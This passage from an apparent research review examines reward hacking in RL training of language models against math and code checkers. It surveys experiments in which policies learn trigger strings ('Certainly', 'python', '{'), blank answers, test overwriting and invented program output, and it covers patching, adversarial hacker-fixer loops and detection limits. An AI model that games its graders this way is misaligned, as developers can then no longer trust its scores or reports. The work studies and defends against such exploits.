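Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when it is safe to optimise an imperfect reward, which they call a proxy. Write $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ for the average proxy reward of a policy $\pi$, and $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ for its average true reward. The two rewards are hackable over a set of policies if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

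$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

A proxy reward is hackable if a change of policy could raise it while lowering the true reward. If no such change exists, the proxy is unhackable.

One of their examples is a robot that should clean three rooms, each worth 1 point. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable if the robot simply chooses which rooms to clean. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone (true value 1) above cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen (true value 2).

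Their main result covers all stochastic policies, which can choose each action with any probability. A proxy is unhackable over these policies only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. Considering only policies that score well on the proxy doesn't avoid the problem.

Two hypothetical policies answering one math question show why the condition is so strict:

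| | Right | Wrong, no trigger | Wrong, with trigger | Checker's average reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0.6 | 60% |
| Policy B | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.7 | 50% |

If a checker accepts even one wrong answer or rejects even one correct answer, a less accurate policy can earn a higher average reward than a more accurate one. Suppose one policy gets a question right 80% of the time but writes half of those correct answers in a form the checker can't read. Its average reward is 0.4. Another policy is right only 50% of the time but always writes readable answers, so it gets 0.5.

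A checker is therefore unhackable on a question only if it gives every possible response the same verdict or makes no mistake on any of them. This definition of hackability covers much more than rewarded wrong answers. For example, even a strict checker that accepts only the digits of a whole number is hackable, because it rejects "7.0" when the answer is 7, although a policy trained against it gains nothing from writing the wrong number.

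The theorem also shows only that the worse policy exists, not that training would lead to it. Skalse and colleagues make no assumption about the path training takes, because they consider deep reinforcement learning too unpredictable, and they call their definitions conservative. GRPO can reinforce a trigger only after the policy has produced it in a rollout. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the condition for unhackability "clearly too restrictive" and argues that a definition of reward hacking should distinguish reasonable proxies from rewards unrelated to the goal.

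Skalse and colleagues do find that when the set of policies is finite, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. (*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition in this theorem: the policies must differ in more than one direction in how often they take each action.) A training run passes through a finite number of policies, one per update, but the theorem guarantees only that a suitable proxy exists, and a particular checker may not be one, even after patching.

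### Do stronger policies find more gaps?

The older evidence for abrupt exploitation comes from small agents trained from scratch. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt gave agents nine deliberately flawed rewards in simulations of traffic, a pandemic, blood glucose control and an Atari game. They varied the agents' capability, mainly by changing neural network size. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of these it fell abruptly once the network passed a certain size.

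In one of the abrupt cases, the agent controlled cars joining a motorway. The true goal was a short average commute, but the agent was rewarded for high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge the cars smoothly. Larger ones stopped the cars on the slip road so that motorway traffic never had to slow down, which meant the stopped cars never reached their destinations. The reward had been flawed from the start, but tests with only the smaller networks would not have revealed it.

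Longer training could have a similar effect. In the Atari game, the flawed reward and the true one rose together at first, but further training on the flawed reward then lowered the true one. However, four of the nine flaws did not lower the true reward as the networks grew, and Pan and colleagues did not patch a reward and retrain.

Later work on language models doesn't show a simple rise in hacking with capability. *SpecBench* (2026) compares coding models by the gap between their scores on tests they can see and on hidden tests. Nearly all did very well on the visible tests. Stronger models did better on the hidden ones, so their gaps were smaller, but even the strongest had a gap. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that larger models hacked less, though a 32-billion-parameter model with the better reward design still had a hacking rate of 11.9%.

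Task difficulty may explain part of this. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models in text games with built-in opportunities to cheat, and most cheated more as the games got harder. A stronger policy has less need to exploit a grader on the same tasks, but developers usually give stronger policies harder tasks.

GRPO reinforces exploits especially strongly on hard problems, where few rollouts earn the reward. In a group of eight rollouts, each rewarded rollout gets an advantage of +1.29 if three earn the reward, but +2.65 if only one does. On a problem that the policy can't solve, the only rewarded rollout may well be an exploit.

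Something like this happened in the training of Kevin, a model that writes code for graphics processors. *Kevin* (2025) reports that an early seven-billion-parameter model often copied the reference implementation instead of writing its own. The team switched to a stronger 32-billion-parameter model. When asked to combine several operations into one efficient program, this model rewrote the easy ones and left the computationally heavy ones to the existing library. The team then gave no reward to any response that used the library's functions. The stronger model no longer needed the first exploit but found another, as the pessimistic view would predict, though two models and one new rule are limited evidence.

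Stronger policies may also make mistakes that are harder to catch. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 68% of wrong responses from weaker models but only 17% from stronger ones. That verifier worked without reference answers, so a wrong answer could pass by being plausible. Plausibility alone doesn't get a wrong answer past a checker that compares it with a stored reference answer. Gupta and Joshi therefore treat it as a hypothesis that such checkers get worse as policies improve.

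### A patched judge under renewed attack

The closest test of what happens after a patch used a language model as the judge rather than a rule-based checker. It is the experiment described earlier from *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025), in which five of ten training runs on MATH collapsed. Each run trained a model with half a billion parameters against Qwen3-30B as the judge, with 500 steps and 8,000 rollouts.

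To make the judge harder to exploit, they first searched for short strings that it would accept in place of a solution. They searched a language model's most probable continuations, up to seven tokens long, to find text that a policy might plausibly write. They then fine-tuned the judge on these strings, along with ordinary right and wrong answers, and trained new policies against it.

| MATH, ten runs with each judge | Original judge | Fine-tuned judge |
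|---|---|---|
| Mean false positives per run | 655 | 42 |
| Median false positives per run | 168 | 40 |
| Runs with at least 200 false positives | 5 | 0 |
| Rewarded responses that were right | 52.5% | 87.9% |

A few disastrous runs raised the original judge's mean, so the medians better reflect the typical improvement. On GSM8K, collapsed runs fell from three in ten to none, bringing the total number of prevented collapses to eight. These counts are approximate because Li and colleagues marked a response as right if the reference answer appeared anywhere in it or matched it numerically.

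The patch also worked against blank responses, an exploit it hadn't specifically targeted. These made up most of the original judge's false positives, and the number accepted fell from 11,594 to 74 across both datasets.

Li and colleagues then repeated the search with a different random seed and two other language models, and found 3,954 new strings. They tried these on four hardened judges, two of which were versions of the same model. Each judge accepted at least one new string on between 8.75% and 31% of the questions. The judge used in training did so on 10.25%.

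These percentages are the share of questions on which at least one of the 3,954 strings worked, not the success rate of a typical string. With 400 questions, 10.25% is 41 questions. If only one string worked on each of those 41, a random string tried on a random question would succeed about once in 39,000 attempts. The actual rate could be much higher, but it can't be calculated from the percentages. They show that gaps remained after the patch, but are little evidence of how soon a policy would find one.

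A search of the hardened judges' own probable outputs was less successful. None of the 807 candidates fooled the judge used in training. A second judge accepted none of 50, and a third accepted 18 of 685. Fifteen of those 18 contained a fake reference answer, which the judge apparently used instead of the real one to check the response. One of the other three was correct.

Li and colleagues did not test further rounds of hardening. In their experiment, one patch greatly reduced exploitation for 500 steps. An outside search could still find gaps, but the experiment did not show that a policy would learn to use them.

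### What a search can miss

Two other judges in the same work show that a search run outside training can poorly predict what happens during training. The first, general-verifier, accepted strings from the search on fewer than 4% of questions in every dataset. But when it supplied the reward, all five training runs collapsed, and about half of the rollouts were false positives. The policy had found an exploit that the search hadn't tested for. It wrote unfinished solutions with no answer, and the verifier generated an answer of its own while assessing them and then approved it.

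The second, Omni-Judge, looked far more vulnerable, because the search found strings that fooled it on more than 96% of questions in each of three math datasets. But the small policy didn't produce those strings during training, and the run without hardening didn't collapse. Omni-Judge also rejected the blank responses that had fooled Qwen3-30B.

The first result supports the pessimistic view, because training exposed a serious gap in a judge that had passed an extensive test. The second supports the counterargument that a gap matters only if the policy can reach it.

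Li and colleagues also trained a seven-billion-parameter policy against the original Qwen3-30B judge. Its three runs had 96, 164 and 191 false positives, and 85% of its rewarded responses were correct. They conclude that the stronger policy exploited the judge less. The evidence is weak, since the larger policy's median of 164 false positives was close to the smaller policy's 168. It avoided the worst collapses, but if each run had a 50% chance of collapsing, all three would avoid it one time in eight.

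### Repeated rounds of attack and repair

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* studies repeated patching of agent benchmarks, using models prompted to cheat rather than policies trained on the reward. One model attacks a grader, another repairs it, and a third checks that honest solutions still pass. The process repeats because blocking one exploit pushes the attacker towards others. In one task that required a working virtual display, attackers separately passed the grader with fake software packages, a fake process and a fake program that printed the expected screen sizes.

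The results differed between benchmarks. On KernelBench, which asks for fast programs for graphics processors, the success rate of attacks by Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 61% to zero. On Terminal Bench, the rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 39% to 17%. The KernelBench tasks share one grader, so a fix for one task can protect all of them, while Terminal Bench has separate tests for each task. A math answer checker is more like KernelBench's grader in this respect. But part of the improvement on KernelBench came from repairs that also blocked a legitimate way of loading code.

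The follow-up, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, tested attackers that could read the grader's code. The 12.1% success rate reported earlier for Claude Opus 5 came from attacks without that access. When attackers had it, repeated rounds of repair lowered the rate from 99.3% to only 63.1%. One large repair based on up to 15 successful attacks did worse, leaving the rate at 72.5% or higher.

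The success rate with access to the code fell each time the team measured it. This fits either view, because the fixes were still helping when the repairs stopped, but many gaps remained. The attacker's knowledge also matters. A policy usually receives only a reward, but the code of popular math checkers is public, and a language model might have been trained on it before reinforcement learning began.

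### An exploit that receded and returned

Exploitation can remain a risk even after attempts fall. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small language models on programming problems and let them overwrite the function that tested their solutions, though the prompts never told them to. Code that compiled earned 0.5 points, and passing every test earned another 3.

At first, the models replaced the tests in many rollouts, but their own solutions failed the new tests. These attempts earned little reward, and after about 10 steps the models mostly went back to trying to solve the problems. From about step 25, they began replacing the tests again, this time with print statements that could not fail. This method soon dominated training. Wu and Tang saw the same three phases with five random seeds for each model.

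Whether cheating returned depended on how often honest work earned a reward. Phi-4-mini kept solving the easier problems and never went back to overwriting the tests. Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer of them, went back. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update. The lower the limit, the sooner successful cheating returned.

According to Gupta and Joshi, Phi-4-mini ended up cheating in 99.9% of cases and solved only 1.2% of problems when it couldn't cheat. To reduce cheating, Wu and Tang identified a pattern in the model's internal activity associated with shortcuts and lowered the advantage of rollouts that showed it. This cut the cheating rate, but only to 24.9%.

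The sequence is a reason to keep looking for exploits after a known one disappears from the rollouts. But the first attempts failed without any patch, because the models wrote tests they couldn't pass. A policy that answers math questions also can't normally rewrite its checker. Wu and Tang say they chose this access to make hacking easy to study, not because it is typical.

### From judges to answer checkers

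Most of this evidence comes from graders that are much easier to attack than a math parser. A judge reads free text, and almost any change in wording could affect its verdict. A parser can receive just as many strings, but a few fixed rules reject most of them. A blank response, the main exploit of Qwen3-30B, normally leaves a rule-based checker with nothing to compare.

A small set of rules doesn't guarantee that a checker can't be exploited. DeepSeek's false proofs passed because of a fault in the code around Lean's strict kernel. Still, the view that patching only delays exploitation has no known example from math answer checking of a policy that learned an exploit, lost it to a patch and then learned another.

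The view that patching only delays exploitation is more persuasive when the checker or its data keep changing, because developers can open a new gap whenever they loosen a rule to accept correct answers in a new form.

New training data can have the same effect without any change to the code. The rule in NeMo RL's checker that turns the equation of a plane into a bare 0 is harmless when the answers are all whole numbers. If the developers later add geometry problems whose answers are equations of planes, answering 0 will earn full reward on them, and the policy may discover this thousands of steps into training.

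## Does a late exploit show a new ability or the slow discovery of an old gap?

If a policy starts answering 0 to questions about planes at step 5,000, the step number isn't enough to tell why. The policy may have gained an ability it lacked before, or it may have written that answer by chance for the first time. This question is central to a third view of patching, which holds that the outcome depends on whether the policy can reach a remaining gap and then repeat the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. On this view, a checker with many gaps could be safer than a checker with one, if the policy reaches none of the many but happens to produce the trigger for the one.

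### Waiting for a rare trigger

In the earlier example, a trigger appears in one rollout per 100,000, and the policy's ability never changes. With 256 rollouts per step instead of 512, the average wait for the trigger's first appearance doubles to about 390 steps. Individual runs would vary widely, with a 23% chance that the trigger appears within 100 steps and a 28% chance that it still hasn't appeared after 500.

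The calculation assumes that every rollout has the same independent chance of containing the trigger, and that this chance stays fixed until the trigger first appears. Neither assumption holds in real training, because the policy changes with every update and some questions are more likely to produce the trigger than others. If learning to write shorter answers made the trigger ten times as likely, the average wait would fall to 39 steps.

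Suppose the trigger appears in one of eight rollouts in a group, the checker accepts it, and the other seven rollouts are wrong and earn nothing. The accepted rollout then gets the advantage of a lone success, (1 − 0.125)/0.331 ≈ +2.65 (or +2.47 with $G-1$ in the variance). If the other seven are right, all eight earn the reward and the advantage is zero. A trigger that first appears on an easy question may therefore have no effect on the policy.

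It also takes many rewarded rollouts to turn a trigger into an exploit. Suppose, for illustration, that each rewarded appearance doubles the trigger's probability. The average waits for successive appearances are then 390 steps, 195, 98 and so on, which add up to about 780. Half of that time passes before the first appearance, while the rise from one rollout in 3,000 to most rollouts takes only about 24 steps. On a graph, the policy would seem to have suddenly learned something new, although it could have produced the trigger from the start.

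### Planted errors in an arithmetic checker

Egashira and colleagues studied triggers that were already within a policy's reach. They took an accurate rule-based checker for decimal sums and planted one error in it at a time, while the accurate version supplied an oracle reward. The two main policies, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, began with roughly 20% of the sums right. After training for 500 steps, the researchers tested them on 500 new sums:

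| Planted error | Qwen, % right | OLMo, % right | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 | Normal learning |
| Accepts half of wrong responses at random | 82.2 | 87.4 | Delay |
| Rejects right responses that contain a common LaTeX bracket | 85.2 | 93.0 | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the reference | 69.2 | 54.3 | Plateau |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 | Plateau |
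| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 | Collapse |

In a plateau, accuracy rises and then stalls. The checker with the tolerance error was accepting nearly every wrong answer by about step 50. Almost all rollouts then earned the same reward, so the policies had little to learn from.

The two trigger words had very different effects because the policies learned different ways of responding along with them. With "Certainly", they mostly put the word in front of a normal solution. With "python", they wrote code they could not run and then made up its output. One response gave −33.054 for a sum whose answer is 79.637.

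To explain such differences, Egashira and colleagues measured how responses containing a trigger do when the accurate checker scores them. Let $S_t$ be the set of responses that contain trigger $t$, and let $A^*(y_i)$ be the advantage that response $y_i$ would get from accurate rewards. The trigger's conditional advantage is

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i).$$

For example, if half the responses in each group are right, a right response has an advantage of +1 and a wrong one −1. If three of every four responses with the trigger are right, $C(t)$ is (3 − 1)/4 = +0.5. A positive value means the policy tends to write the trigger in responses that also solve the problem.

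The researchers then tried about 60 three-word phrases as triggers, with a separate training run of up to 300 steps for each. Four of them illustrate the pattern:

| Phrase | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | Final oracle reward | What the policy wrote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 | Sound working that kept using the phrase |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 | The prompt, over and over |
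| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 | Sound working that kept using the phrase |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 | Sound working without the phrase |

The phrase "let me verify" complicates the waiting-time example because it died out even though the checker accepted any response that contained it. At 5.9%, it would have appeared about 15 times in the first step. It probably died out because the policy was also getting better at the sums, and once most responses in a group earn the reward with correct answers, a trigger brings little or no advantage. A policy can therefore find a gap and then stop exploiting it without any patch.

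Even the rarer phrases in this experiment appeared in about 5% of responses, 5,000 times as often as a trigger with a 1 in 100,000 chance. The results are good evidence about which triggers a policy keeps, but they don't show how long a policy takes to find a rare one.

### The same error with different policies

Whether a planted error did damage also depended on the policy. The "python" error ruined both base models. But when Egashira and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already fine-tuned to follow instructions, the model never wrote "python" during training, so it learned about as well as with an accurate checker. This contrast strongly supports the view that the outcome depends on whether the policy's outputs trigger the error.

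However, that model did badly when the checker accepted answers within a tolerance. Its accuracy levelled off at a tolerance of one part in ten thousand and eventually fell at every larger one. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the model could already produce nearly right answers, so rewarding them put little pressure on it to improve. Qwen2.5-Math's public grading code also uses a tolerance of one part in ten thousand, which lets 79.640 pass for 79.637. The planted error therefore closely matches a real gap, although sums with several decimal places make near misses unusually common.

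A policy also has to be able to repeat a trigger. In one set of runs, the checker accepted any response whose length fell within a certain range. In most of these runs, the checker never accepted more than 30% of wrong responses, presumably because the policy couldn't control response length precisely. When the "python" error worked only half the time, the policies didn't exploit it.

Qwen switched to Chinese when the checker rejected answers in English. OLMo instead added repetitive English words to its responses, which got past langdetect, the program that identified the language. OLMo's answers still had to be right, so this wasn't an exploit in the sense of a rewarded wrong answer. But in a run of at most 500 steps, it found a weakness in langdetect that the researchers hadn't planted.

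The policies differed more when the rejection of English was combined with the "Certainly" error. Qwen learned more slowly than normal, because its Chinese responses rarely contained "Certainly", while OLMo's accuracy collapsed completely.

Model size made less difference. Egashira and colleagues repeated the main experiment with OLMo3-32B for 250 steps and got the same mixture of delays, plateaus and collapses.

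### A trigger that survived accurate grading

Egashira and colleagues also tried to limit the damage by using the accurate checker for some of the steps. Using it for one step in ten kept the policies improving where accuracy would otherwise have levelled off, but only slowed the collapse caused by "python". Using it for half of the steps prevented that collapse.

In most of these runs, the policies learned to solve the sum but kept including the trigger, and the flawed checker's false-positive rate still rose to 1. A trigger like "Certainly" does little harm while nearly all the answers are right. If developers later added harder questions and relied on the flawed checker alone, wrong answers would earn full reward from the start. This would look like a late exploit, although the policy had learned the trigger long before.

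### Wrong programs that did not spread

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, ran the experiment mentioned earlier in which faulty tests for MBPP programming problems inflated the reward by 8.37 points. The grader was rule-based, and its gaps occurred naturally. Zhang compared MBPP's own tests, about three per problem, with a stricter set of about 105 per problem by training separate copies of small models on each.

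With the original tests, wrong programs made up 14.5% of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct's rewarded rollouts in the first quarter of a 400-step run and 15.2% in the last quarter. Chance could easily explain that rise. Zhang then trained two other models for 800 steps and again found no clear growth. The statistical test was weak for one of them, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, because it would have missed a rise of about four points 63% of the time.

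The policies had an incentive to write wrong programs, because in 12% to 14% of the groups with an accepted program, every accepted program was wrong. But the wrong programs had little in common. On the problem that produced them most persistently, all 55 that Zhang confirmed as wrong were different. The untrained models also made the same kinds of mistake, which suggests that the tests were rewarding old errors rather than a newly learned exploit.

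A program that wrongly passes the tests for one problem earns no reward on the next problem, whereas answering "Certainly" worked on every sum. Some gaps in math checkers can likewise be exploited on many questions, and others on only a few. For example, one exploit is to answer just 0 whenever a question asks for the equation of a plane. Training could reinforce that much more easily than answering 1,200 in place of 12, which works only on questions whose answer is 12.

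### Six models that left the tests alone

A trigger that works on every question doesn't guarantee exploitation either. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) asked models to combine a set of numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model could edit both the file for its expression and the file containing the rule-based test. It could have earned the reward on every problem by making the test always return "True".

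Of eight instruction-tuned models, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. The other six got better at the arithmetic. Size doesn't explain the difference, because a model with three billion parameters cheated while some with seven or eight billion did not.

Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the resistant models on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. All the solutions had passed the test, but o4-mini had cheated in about 1.2% of them. After this, several of the models learned to cheat within about 100 steps, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up cheating on 96.3% of problems. Overwriting a test takes little skill, so the examples probably made the models more likely to try something they could already do.

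The examples also affected how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had seen no examples, changed the target number to match an expression it could compute. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct overrode the test, as o4-mini sometimes had. Llama3.1-8B went through the same preparation but still hardly ever cheated.

### Predicting which gap a policy will exploit first

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turned reach into a number that researchers can measure before training. They worked with judges rather than rules, and with 14 known patterns that judges sometimes accept, such as a lone "{". If a policy writes a pattern with probability $p$, the judge accepts it with probability $f$, and each step has $N$ rollouts, the pattern's exposure is

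$$N \times p \times f,$$

the number of rewards it should earn per step at the start. With 256 rollouts, a pattern that appears in 2% of responses and fools the judge 60% of the time has an exposure of about 3.

Before any special preparation, only 19 of 174,760 responses from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct contained one of these patterns, or about 1 in 9,200. Three control runs of 300 steps produced no exploit. Neither did a further run against a judge known to be exploitable, although five of its 76,800 rollouts contained such a pattern. Together, the patterns were about eleven times as common as the 1 in 100,000 trigger, but they did not develop into an exploit in any of these runs.

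Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned the policy on data in which each pattern replaced 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. Of the 33 main runs that started from these policies, 12 led to an exploit, and in all 12 the pattern with the highest exposure took off first. The pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only six. All the exploits occurred on hard questions, where few honest attempts earned a reward, and none on easy ones.

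Lyu and colleagues counted an exploit as starting when its share of test outputs had risen by five percentage points. By then, each exploited pattern had earned between 234 and 804 rewards. The patterns therefore spread far more slowly than if they had doubled with every reward, so a trigger could first appear long before the exploit's onset. For a 1-in-100,000 trigger that is always accepted, their fitted line would put the onset beyond step 100,000, though that is an extrapolation far outside their data.

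The results also help explain why a policy trained behind Math-Verify exploited a fine-tuned judge but not the original model that judge was tuned from. Earlier tests averaged over many lone symbols and found only a small difference between the two judges. Lyu and colleagues tested single strings and found that the fine-tuned judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. When they trained the same starting policies on hard questions against each judge, the fine-tuned judge was exploitable in all three runs and the original was exploitable in one.

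In four more runs, the researchers imitated a patch by adding a rule that rejected one of the patterns. All four runs still ended in an exploit. When the rule blocked the pattern that had originally come first, another took its place, and exploitation began only 10 or 20 steps later. This supports the view that patching only delays exploitation, but the researchers had seeded all 14 patterns themselves, so they knew that other triggers were within reach.

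One exploit can also replace another without a patch. In six runs, Lyu and colleagues seeded only two patterns. In three of these runs, the second pattern took off 10, 20 and 130 steps after the first and had replaced it by the end. The judge accepted the second pattern more often than the first, but the policy had rarely written it at the start.

### Predicting when an exploit will take over

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied the onset of cheating in coding tasks with rule-based tests and two planted loopholes. A policy could overwrite the tests or hard-code the outputs of examples shown in the prompt. They recorded 325 training runs and defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts cheated.

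A policy that cheated more often before training didn't always reach that point sooner. This may not conflict with the results on judges, because Lyu and colleagues compared patterns competing within the same run, while Deng and colleagues compared runs with different models and settings. The learning rate, the order of the questions, the number of rollouts per question and chance could all change the onset.

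The simulator SimHack tracks the probability of a correct, cheating or other response to each question. It uses a few real runs to estimate how each batch of rollouts changes those probabilities. After being fitted to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, it predicted the median onset of cheating for a four-billion-parameter model under eight new settings, with an average error of 11.3%. Estimating the same medians from five real runs per setting gave an error of 23.5%, so a single observed onset is a very noisy measurement.

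More rollouts per question could bring the onset forward, as expected from the waiting-time example. Putting easy questions first also led to an earlier onset than many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this leaves the hard questions together at the end, where honest solutions are rare. The four orders they chose with the simulator had onsets 96.6% later on average than four ordinary orders, although the questions and the loophole were the same.

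SimHack needs examples of the exploit from earlier runs, so it can't predict when a policy will find a gap that nobody has seen it use.

### When a better starting policy made an exploit worse

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* gives some evidence that ability matters too. Its policies had to name the facts that made an access-control program allow or block a request. The program had only 124,416 possible inputs, so the researchers could compute an exact oracle reward. They trained policies against seven degraded graders, six of them rule-based and one a judge.

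One rule-based grader checked only whether the named facts were enough to settle the decision, so a policy could satisfy it by naming nearly every fact. In one run, the grader's score ended at 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on accurate rewards raised the true score to 0.871 on average.

Before training, the researchers audited each grader by measuring how often it preferred the worse of two explanations and whether it tended to score too high or too low. Together with a short pilot run, the audit predicted whether training would lead to an exploit, a stall because nearly every rollout earned the same reward, weaker learning, or no harm. The judge did no measurable harm. The audit didn't reliably predict how large the damage would be.

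A replication with another model, Phi-3.5-mini, tested the role of ability. When Phi started with a score of 0.672, training with the exploitable grader left it only 0.017 below training with accurate rewards, which could be noise. When it started at 0.764, the difference was 0.087. The researchers had predicted this and conclude that a policy needs some competence before the exploit does damage. However, this is a single comparison, and naming extra facts takes little skill. The better start may also have helped the run with accurate rewards, which would widen the difference.

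### What the onset can distinguish

None of these experiments shows a policy learning to exploit an unplanted gap in a rule-based math answer checker:

| Work | Grader | Where the gap came from |
|---|---|---|
| Egashira and colleagues | Rules for arithmetic | Planted |
| Zhang | Rules (tests for programs) | Already in the tests |
| Khalifa and colleagues | Rules (a test file) | The policy could edit the test |
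| Deng and colleagues | Rules (tests for programs) | Planted |
| Lyu and colleagues | Judges for math answers | Already in the judges, with triggers seeded in the policy |
| *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* | Six sets of rules and one judge, for explanations | Planted |

They do show that the step at which an exploit begins can't by itself separate a new ability from a slow discovery. The exploit of the judge behind Math-Verify began at about step 450 and that of the logic checker at about step 250, yet writing "{" takes no ability and listing the trains takes very little. Even without a new ability, an exploit could begin late because the trigger first appeared late, because its first few hundred rewards came slowly, because it had to displace another exploit, or because the questions became harder.

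If the trigger appears in rollouts from the first training steps, even at a low rate, the policy could already produce it. If it doesn't, researchers can draw more samples from the starting policy. They would need about 300,000 responses for a 95% chance of seeing a trigger with a probability of 1 in 100,000 per response, more than twice the number in a 500-step run with 256 rollouts per step. Finding none would not prove that the policy was unable to produce the trigger.

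Repeating the run with other random seeds only partly helps to tell a new ability from the slow discovery of an old gap. If the onset depends on a single lucky rollout, its standard deviation across seeds should be about as large as its mean. But if an exploit needs about 300 rewards and they arrive at a steady rate, luck mostly averages out and the standard deviation should be only about 6% of the mean. Widely scattered onsets therefore suggest a lucky discovery, while closely grouped ones fit either explanation.

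Increasing the number of rollouts per step is a better test. If the exploit is late because discovery is slow, doubling the rollouts should halve the number of steps before the trigger first appears. If it is late because the policy first had to gain an ability, the onset should follow the policy's progress on honest solutions. The extra rollouts should come from additional questions, because larger groups also change the advantage. A single accepted rollout gets an advantage of +3.87 in a group of sixteen, compared with +2.65 in a group of eight.

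A rerun with a stronger policy can reveal an exploit that the weaker one never used, but this may reflect different habits rather than greater ability. Researchers could check by fine-tuning the weaker policy on a few examples of the exploit, much as Lyu and colleagues and Khalifa and colleagues did. If the policy then keeps using the exploit, it only needed to discover it, and might have done so in a longer run. If it doesn't, as with Llama3.1-8B, it lacks something else, and more samples from the same policy may never produce the exploit.

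## How one could tell that no exploitable gaps remain

Even if all of these tests find no exploit, the checker may still have a gap that a later policy will use. The small number of reported exploits against math answer checkers is also weak evidence that no gaps remain, because teams often evaluate a trained policy with the same checker that supplied the reward. A policy that had learned to fool the checker would also score well in that evaluation.

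### One checker for training and testing

In *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026) describe a fault that affected both the training rewards and the test scores, which came from the same checker. They trained five copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that reads images and text, for 500 GRPO steps each, varying only the random seed. The training data was 400 problems from Geometry3K, a set of geometry questions with diagrams.

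An audit later found that the checker failed to remove a typeset degree mark, so it rejected 62° when the reference was 62. Cakiroglu and colleagues fixed this and re-scored 57,600 stored responses. The fix changed 237 verdicts (0.4%), all from incorrect to correct, so the fault had produced only false negatives.

All five policies had trained with the faulty checker. Cakiroglu and colleagues point out that a policy can change its answer format during training, so the same fault can affect it and the base model differently. For example, a policy that only learned to leave out the degree mark would seem to have improved at geometry.

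Ignoring a symbol makes a checker more lenient, so this fix could make it accept answers it had rejected but was unlikely to make it reject answers it had accepted. Re-scoring would not reveal a wrong answer that both versions accept, so it is not evidence that the checker rejected every wrong answer.

### What a training record cannot reveal

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that even a complete training record gives no advantage in detecting wrong answers that the checker accepts. The record they consider contains every question, response and verdict, along with the policy's parameters, probabilities and gradients.

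The proof compares a case where everything the checker accepts is right with one where some of it is wrong. The checker returns the same verdicts in both cases. If training starts from the same policy with the same random numbers, the first responses are identical, so the rewards, the update and the next responses are too. The two runs therefore leave the same record. A monitor that uses only this record must raise an alarm in both cases or in neither, so it detects real errors exactly as often as it raises false alarms.

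Knowing that some accepted answers are wrong isn't enough for the monitor to identify them. For any accepted response, the verdicts are consistent with at least one scenario in which the monitor would be wrong about it at least half the time. An automatic correction based on the record also can't be guaranteed to make accepted wrong answers rarer without making right answers rarer too.

Moya and colleagues assume that the checker and the mix of questions stay fixed, that the checker accepts every correct answer, and that nobody supplies outside information about correctness. Real math checkers reject many correct answers, as in the Geometry3K case. But allowing for such rejections doesn't help the monitor, because it only adds possibilities that fit the same record.

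The assumption about outside information limits the result much more. Anyone who reads the recorded response "not $7$" can see that it doesn't give 7 as the answer, because they know something about mathematics that the verdicts don't contain. Moya and colleagues accept that such knowledge can rule out some possibilities, so their theorem doesn't mean that every monitor fails on every task.

A rising reward does not show that a checker has no exploitable gaps left. In one simulation, the reward rose regardless of what share of the accepted responses was wrong at the start. When that share was 10%, accuracy rose too. At 30%, accuracy rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

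### Correcting training with audits

Moya and colleagues' remedy is to supply the missing information through audits, which are trusted labels that state whether an accepted response is right. Let $p_G$ be the probability that the policy answers correctly and $p_H$ the probability that it gives a wrong answer that the checker accepts. If the checker accepts every correct answer, its acceptance rate is $p = p_G + p_H$. Ordinary training follows the gradient of $p$, the direction that raises acceptance fastest. The remedy adds the correction

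$$u = -\lambda P_\perp \nabla p_A,$$

where $p_A$ is the probability of the wrong answers covered by the audits, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. The projection $P_\perp$ removes any part of the correction that would change how fast acceptance is rising at that moment. If the correction lowers $p_H$, it must then raise $p_G$ by the same amount.

The guarantee requires the audits to cover every wrong answer that the policy might give and the checker would accept. The correction must also outweigh the reward for those answers.

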